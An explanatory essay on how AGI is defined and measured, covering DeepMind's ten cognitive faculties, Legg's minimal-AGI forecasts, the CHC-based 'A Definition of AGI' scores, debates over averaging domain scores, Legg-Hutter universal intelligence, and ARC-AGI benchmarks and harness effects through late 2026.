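In March 2026, a DeepMind team that included Morris and co-founder Shane Legg proposed a method of measurement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology and neuroscience to divide human cognition into ten faculties, and proposes testing each one instead of trying to list everything people can do.

Eight of the ten faculties are basic. Perception is taking in information, and generation is producing output, including speech, text and movement. Attention is focusing on what matters. Learning is acquiring knowledge and skills, and memory is retaining them. Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching approach. The other two faculties, problem solving and social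 cognition, combine the basic ones.

To test a system, assessors first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers cannot leak into training, and an independent party should audit both tasks and results. The assessors then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten scores. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

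The profile resolves some of the questions the grid left open, because it covers a fixed set of faculties and strength in one cannot hide weakness in another. Averaging is still a problem within each faculty, since someone has to choose the tasks and combine the results into a score. For example, a system that reasons very well about algebra but badly about train timetables could still get a respectable score for reasoning.

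The human baseline has also changed. The 2023 grid compared a system with people skilled at the task, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent. Beating the median member of that group at problem solving is much easier than beating the median engineer at engineering. A system could therefore be above the median on all ten faculties without being a Competent AGI on the grid, and a firm replacing an engineer would learn little from the profile alone. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive tests cannot replace trying a system on the actual work, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real jobs.

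Tools also make testing difficult. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But a history test no longer measures recall if the system can search the internet, so they suggest deciding for each test whether to allow such tools.

The profiles in the paper are hypothetical because many of the tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also think earlier efforts, including ARC-AGI and the ten-domain test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. To help fill the gaps, Google launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the competition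 along with the framework.

### Minimal AGI

Legg has gone back to thresholds for forecasting, because a forecast needs an event that either happens or doesn't. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes a scale with three points. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

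Minimal AGI requires less skill than Competent AGI but tolerates fewer gaps. A system that matched the median lawyer, programmer and translator could be Competent on the grid, but it would not be minimal AGI if it failed at something almost any adult can do. A system with the abilities of an ordinary adult and no particular expertise would be minimal AGI, but only Emerging when compared with skilled workers. Like a new recruit, it may be very useful to an employer but could not immediately take over from the firm's accountant.

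Legg proposes a test in which teams of people would spend months looking for ordinary cognitive tasks that the system fails. The system would pass if they found none. The choice of a task list matters less in this test because the testers can try anything, but they would still have to agree on what people "typically" do. For example, running a vending machine at a profit is a fair test of an AI's usefulness, but many people would lose money at it.

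In September 2026, Legg still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview. On November 25, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His test takes months, so a laboratory that built a minimal AGI in the fall of 2027 might not be able to show it before the year ended.

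## A definition based on human intelligence tests

In October 2025, five months before DeepMind proposed its ten faculties, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which grades two models on a similar list. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, and they test for it with tasks adapted from the intelligence tests that psychologists give to people. Scores run from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, which some later papers still use.

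The score measures general cognitive ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and the specialized know-how that employers pay for, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system that scored 100% would be more like a very able graduate on the first day in an accountant's office. Its ability to learn the accountant's job would depend largely on long-term memory, one of the ten domains, where both models scored zero.

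### How factor analysis produced the theory

The list of domains comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory starts from Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

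Some tests correlate more strongly than others, and factor analysis describes the pattern. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.64, and so do rotation and jigsaws, but any verbal test correlates with any spatial test at only 0.36. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce these correlations. A test's correlation with a factor is its "loading", and when two tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on it. A verbal factor and a spatial factor would therefore account for both correlations of 0.64 if each test had a loading of 0.8 on its factor (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

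For tests to correlate at 0.36 across the groups, the verbal and spatial factors must correlate at about 0.56 (0.36 divided by 0.64). A more general factor, on which each loads at 0.75, would account for this correlation. The result is a hierarchy with specific skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and general intelligence, or *g*, at the top.

In 1993 John Carroll published a huge survey of such studies that found this three-level structure. Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, later combined it with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones in the combined theory. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this theory, so it was a sensible source for a list of human mental abilities.

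But the factors describe how people differ from one another, not the parts of a mind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a single capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether such a capacity exists, and the statistics could also arise because different tests draw on overlapping sets of skills. Factor analysis also cannot detect abilities that everyone has. Practically every healthy adult can remember meeting someone an hour ago, so a test of this ability would show no differences between them and produce no factor, although hardly anyone could hold a job without it.

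### Ten domains and their scores

*A Definition of AGI* uses ten equally weighted domains. It leaves out smell, touch and movement, and it splits long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving what is already stored. The sample tasks below are shortened from the paper, and the scores are out of 10.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Decide whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
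| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve word problems, algebra and calculus questions | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
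| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 (10 of 30 points) comes from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. The scoring is also coarse. Four of the ten points for retrieval are for avoiding hallucinations (confident statements that are false). Neither model earned any of them, so the total doesn't reflect any progress OpenAI made on hallucinations between 2023 and 2025.

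Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The choice of domains also affects the score. McGrew's list of 16 abilities has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, which the definition splits into two domains. If the definition combined them and averaged their scores, there would be nine domains and GPT-5 would get 61%.

The definition describes tasks instead of providing a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders can give the same model different scores. A score of 100% is also a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents somebody who has mastered everything tested, rather than somebody with a college degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus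 or cannot keep a beat, and would presumably score below 100%, though how far below is unclear without a robust human baseline.

No model released in 2026 appears to have a published score. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and *A minimal dynamical model*, which came out in November, relied on the 2025 scores. Those scores certainly no longer describe the best systems. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of AI is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". If so, the best systems would probably earn points for retrieval that GPT-5 missed, though their scores for memory storage might change less.

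### The zero for memory

The storage tasks are things that people do at work without noticing, such as remembering the name of somebody they met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the office agreed on earlier in the week. Language models have trouble with these tasks because their parameters are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use them. What a user tells the model is held only in its context, the text it is currently taking as input. Each new conversation starts with a new context, so the information is lost unless other software has saved it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

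It is also a serious obstacle to replacing people. Suppose a small firm has 200 peculiarities that its bookkeeper has to know, such as a client who always pays in two installments. Each comes up once a month and takes the manager ten minutes to explain. A human bookkeeper needs each explanation once, which takes the manager about 33 hours in total. A model that starts afresh every time needs 2,400 explanations a year, which take 400 hours. The firm would have to pay someone to do that work, which is about a fifth of a full-time job, so the model might not be a substitute even if it were better at accounting than the bookkeeper.

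The manager could write the explanations down. Two hundred notes of 50 words each come to 10,000 words, and a harness can put all of them into the model's context at the start of every job. If the notes grow too long for that, the harness can retrieve only the relevant ones. People rely on records too, as when a doctor with 2,000 patients reads a patient's file before each appointment.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload the mechanism a model uses to pick out what matters in its input, so relying on them fails when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. Retrieval finds facts in a database, but it does not give the system a memory that grows and changes with experience. They suggest that a real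 solution might be a small set of extra parameters that the system keeps adjusting as it works.

For the bookkeeping example, the reply seems right. The notes solve the manager's problem, and a firm has no reason to care whether its bookkeeper's memory is in a neural network or a text file. The paper's answer is stronger where the knowledge is hard to write down. After a year, a good bookkeeper can often tell that an invoice is odd before being able to say why. The system must also recognize when a situation calls for a note. If no person maintains the notes, the system must decide what to record and correct the entries that turn out to be wrong.

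It is unclear whether a system with good notes would pass the test. The sample tasks measure only behavior, so a model that had saved a summary of last weekend's film could answer the question about it. But the paper treats notes and retrieval as ways of hiding a missing ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. Two careful graders could therefore give the same agent very different memory scores.

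The available evidence suggests that 2026 systems retain information much better within a task than between tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores reported by the AGI Society show how much a harness can help GPT-6 Astra by preserving its reasoning between requests. However, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, observes that the notation Astra invents for itself in unfamiliar environments disappears after use and does not accumulate across tasks. A person who invented a useful shorthand would still have it the next day. The observation about Astra comes from a single commentary, not a controlled test. The DeepMind team found in March that there are few good tests of learning over time, so nobody can say very precisely how far continual learning has come.

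### What an average does to a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but they add up the scores for ten domains, so a system with a severe weakness can still get a high total. They acknowledge this problem with the example of a system that scores 90% overall and 0% for memory storage, which they say would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

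The total is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a low score lowers the result much more.

| Score in nine domains | Score in the tenth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 100% | 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

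The systems in the first and last rows have the same arithmetic mean but different geometric means. However, one lucky answer might raise the tenth score from 0% to 1%, which would raise the geometric mean from 0% to 63%.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes two assumptions behind any such total. The first is that a point means the same thing in every domain, so that five points in mathematics are as much of an improvement as five points in hearing. Scoring both from 0 to 100 does not make this true. The second, which Reynolds calls compensability, is that a gain in one domain can make up for a failure in another. This assumption may be acceptable in a summary, but not where one kind of failure would rule a system out.

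Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between the two means by using a whole family of them. With *s* for the score in each of the ten domains, the formula is

$$AGI_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1 to measure "coherence". GPT-5 scores 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0 and almost 0% at −0.5 or below. Its average is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

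If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which is how GPT-5 gets a geometric mean of 16% despite the zero in the table above. That value was chosen, not measured. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its coherence score by 12 points, to about 36%. No memory test is accurate enough to show which replacement is right.

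The coherence score also depends mostly on one domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its coherence score would be about 55%, more than double GPT-5's, while its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points. Fourati considers this sensitivity a strength because fixing the worst weakness should help most. He also points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is close to the 18% that a stronger version of GPT-5 got on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, but the two percentages are unrelated.

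Averaging causes the same problem within each domain. GPT-5's 60% for hearing comes from full marks for recognizing speech, a good score for its voice, and zeros for rhythm, musical judgment and the sounds that make up words. Fourati finds that using a geometric mean of the parts instead lowers hearing to nearly zero and on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all its parts count equally. Applying the strict rule at every level leads to the conclusion that GPT-5 can do almost nothing, which its users know is false.

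A more basic objection is that not every domain is essential. A deaf lawyer would score close to zero for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean very low, but nobody would say that the lawyer lacked general intelligence or could not practice law. Other abilities can compensate for a lack of hearing, at least in many jobs, but not for an inability to learn from last week's work, because nearly every job requires it. Neither kind of mean reflects this difference, because both treat the ten domains alike.

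### Whether human factors describe machines

Even a perfect way of combining the ten scores would depend on the ten domains being the right ones for a machine. CHC theory describes which abilities rise and fall together among people, who have similar brains, grow up in bodies and learn to talk before they learn to read. A language model shares none of these traits, so its abilities may cluster differently.

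An intelligence test samples a person's abilities. A psychologist might ask for the meanings of 30 words, and a person who knows them almost certainly knows thousands more. That inference is safe because the test's designers have checked it on large numbers of people. It may not hold for a model, because the model's training data could have included a published copy of the test, or the model could be good at defining words and bad at using them. Testing humans cannot show whether an adapted question measures the same thing in a machine, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes is an open question.

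*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was the first attempt to find human-like factors in models. It found three, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. Language modeling has no obvious counterpart in an intelligence test.

Ilić and Gignac tested the theory more directly, using the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks under four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. If models were like people, four factors should have appeared below a general one. They found a strong general factor but only one group factor below it, which combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. This makes some sense, because models learn both from the same text. A child can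 read fluently without knowing any chemistry, but training a larger model on more text usually improves both its reading and its subject knowledge.

The result is fairly weak evidence against applying the theory to machines. The models came from a public collection in March 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The 12 benchmarks cover four abilities and include no tests of long-term memory, vision or hearing, so nobody has checked whether models' scores on different tests within each of those domains are correlated. Some benchmarks may also be assigned to the wrong ability. One test of fluid reasoning, for instance, asks the model to pick the most plausible ending for a short description of everyday life, which may depend more on common knowledge.

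Any structure that AI abilities have may also be temporary. Krakauer followed four benchmarks over several generations of models and found that a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that the second figure comes from just four models, so it is only weak evidence of a change. Still, developers can change how they build models in a few months, whereas human abilities have had the same broad structure for as long as psychologists have measured them.

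Psychologists also use "general intelligence" differently. They mean the correlation between abilities, which exists among low scorers as well as high scorers. Ilić and Gignac mention a 2024 proposal to define AGI the same way. Under that definition, a population of weak models would show general intelligence as long as the models that were better at arithmetic were also better at reading. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the psychologists' list of abilities but set a level that an AI must reach, and the evidence for the list does not establish what that level should be.

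Reynolds offers a reasonable way to keep what is useful in the definition, which is to use CHC theory to organize a test's content. Even if machines do not share the human factors, this keeps the test from consisting entirely of one familiar kind of question. Treating a domain score as a measure of an underlying capacity requires further evidence from machines, and using it to predict performance at work requires still more. Reynolds cites a 2026 experiment by Jung and colleagues, who ranked models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behavior on matching tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks. Because these are attitudes rather than abilities, the finding may not apply to memory or mathematics, but nobody has shown that human ability tests predict models' behavior any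 better.

The theory has already proved useful as a checklist. Most popular benchmarks in 2025 tested knowledge, mathematics and code, where GPT-5 was strong. Hendrycks and colleagues worked through a list of abilities that psychologists had drawn up for other purposes, including memory, and found that GPT-5 could not retain new information over the long term, as any office assistant does in daily work.

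## ARC-AGI: generality as the ability to learn new tasks

DeepMind's ten faculties and the intelligence-test definition both provide a list of human abilities to test a system against. Another tradition defines intelligence as the ability to handle tasks nobody prepared the system for. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", one of many definitions that Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) quotes. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to measure this capacity directly.

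### Performance in every possible environment

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards for how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

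To turn this into a measure, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's performance in all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

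The term 2^−K(μ) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, the weighting rewards agents that expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, as most people do, even though a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and continues with 58.

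Nobody can calculate an agent's score, because *K* is not computable. A researcher can find a short program for something but can't always prove that it is the shortest. That would mean checking every shorter program, and no general procedure can identify in advance which ones never stop running. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to get around this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

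The score would also be a poor guide to whether an AI could replace a person. A program that described an accountant's office, with its clients and tax rules, would be very long, so success there would add almost nothing to the total. An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a difference of 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

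### Efficiency instead of skill

Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The AI researcher François Chollet made this difference the basis of a definition. In Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. In simplified form:

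$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over new tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

"Difficulty of generalizing" is how far the task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but the first would rate far higher under Chollet's definition. A third program might play well immediately because its programmer wrote in the strategy, and that built-in knowledge would also lower its rating.

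Chollet's full formula measures these quantities with program lengths, so it has the same problem as universal intelligence. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoids the calculation by trying to hold the denominator constant. Each task is new, gives the test-taker only a few examples, and assumes only "core knowledge" that people have from early life, such as the fact that objects hold together and can be inside one another.

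The real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. The smaller, made-up puzzle below works the same way. Letters stand for blue, red, green and yellow cells, and dots stand for empty ones.

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test

B B . .     R R . .     Y . . .     . . . .     . . . G
B . . .  →  R . . .     . . G G  →  . . Y Y     R . . .  →  ?
. . . .     . . . .     . . G G     . . Y Y     R . . .
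. . . R     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     R . . .
```

After the first example, the rule could be that blue cells turn red and red cells vanish, or that the upper shape takes the lower shape's color. The second example has no blue or red cells, and its larger shape is the lower one, so neither rule works. Both examples fit another rule, in which the larger shape takes the color of the smaller one and the smaller one disappears. The test answer is therefore a green line of three cells down the left side. Solving the puzzle takes some idea of objects and size, but no English or arithmetic, and remembering earlier answers does not help because each real task has its own rule.

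### From 3% to 96% on grid puzzles

People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks require several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the tasks is therefore true of the group, but an individual could score much lower.

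The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years even as developers made them much larger. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, argues that the models could only recall and blend patterns from their training data. Scores rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering, but Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored only 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. By that December, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

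Models probably did not become this much better at learning from three or four examples. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the correct solutions. The private puzzles would then no longer be very new to the model. The foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the colors only as numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning still named green and magenta correctly. In Chollet's terms, part of the higher score came from more experience.

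*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry, that ARC defines intelligence so narrowly around one class of puzzle that it measures only aptitude for that class. A result from the ARC-AGI-2 competition gives this some support. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of GPT-3, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It did far better than o3 had a year and a half earlier, although o3 could also write programs and explain chemistry.

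### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing in the game explains what the keys do or how to win. A model's prompt tells it that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to send its moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

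The designers also tried to stop players from reusing one game's solution in another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This is a rough, practical use of the program lengths in Legg and Hutter's formula. Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different.

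The score depends on how many actions a system takes, because one that tries everything will often win eventually without understanding much. For each level, the scorers divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that beats the baseline can earn a little over 100% on a level, but this cannot make up for levels it failed to finish. Later levels count for more.

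Suppose a system completes the first three levels of a five-level game. It takes 10, 40 and 60 actions on them, where the baselines are 10, 20 and 30. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%. The levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15, so the game score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 25) / 15, or 15%. If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 40%.

The baseline is above typical human performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't count. ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the line "Humans score 100%", but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. A system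 that scores 100% is therefore well above the average adult at these games.

At first, frontier models scored far below even the average tester. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release, 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. The November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are from Faisal's report on the foundation's annual results.

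| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

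GPT-5.6 solved over nine-tenths of ARC-AGI-2 but made almost no progress on the next test of new tasks from the same designers, partly because of the harness. The gap between the two scores casts doubt on ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of learning in general.

### What the harness preserves

A reasoning model works through a problem in private text before it answers. OpenAI found that the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded this text after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part.

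OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's private reasoning from move to move and one to summarize old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it tests every company's models with the same setup, without special settings, to keep the comparison fair. By September it was publishing results from both a standard harness and an adapted one, which it calls the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes.

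The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The adapted harness only returns the model's own earlier work to it and contains no hints about the games. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on private ones, so most of that difference must come from the model.

The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses in general. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers built after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. A harness like that contains people's ideas about how to play. Keeping a model's reasoning is different, because it is an ordinary product setting that would be just as useful for work unrelated to games.

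But some of the gap comes from the model. A system that recorded the right information would lose little when the harness deleted everything else, and models differ in this skill. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, even though Astra has the perfect score on the adapted harness. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which is reasonable to expect of a system that has to hand its work over to a colleague.

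### Why a full score does not prove AGI

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. By the benchmark's standard, Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games.

However, the action count leaves out computation, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 private games in that set, while the human testers earned at most about $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing. The count also leaves out how much practice a model got in training, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's fraction. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, but an outsider can't tell how many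 similar games a developer generated for training.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it has not called Astra AGI. The Next Web reports that OpenAI nevertheless declared the AGI era in September, based on the 99.9% score. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world mostly lacks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks and better performance where a computer can check the answer.

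The games are also short. The designers meant people to finish each one within about 20 minutes, and players don't need to remember anything from one game to the next. A new bookkeeper has to learn for months, from clients who explain themselves badly and a manager who may not mention a mistake until the end of the quarter. A system that failed ARC-AGI-3 with a good harness would probably struggle in that job, but passing shows only that a system can quickly learn how a small, orderly world works, and doesn't test most of what the job requires.

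The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. It has always described the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, so the tests have to change when models close part of that gap, though critics could object that the standard keeps moving. The drawback is that the series can show that AGI has not arrived but can never confirm that it has, since there may always be another gap to test.

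### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialized. In his view, people are good at moving around and dealing with one another, which evolution prepared them for, but bad at chess compared with a cheap computer. They think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to understand.

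LeCun supported this with a calculation. If the optic nerve has a million fibers, each either on or off, it can send 2^1,000,000 different signals. A simple visual task is a rule that answers yes or no to each signal, so there are 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000 possible rules. By LeCun's estimate, about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would describe every connection in a brain, so brains can represent only a vanishingly small share of these rules, at most 2 raised to the power 3.2 × 10¹⁵.

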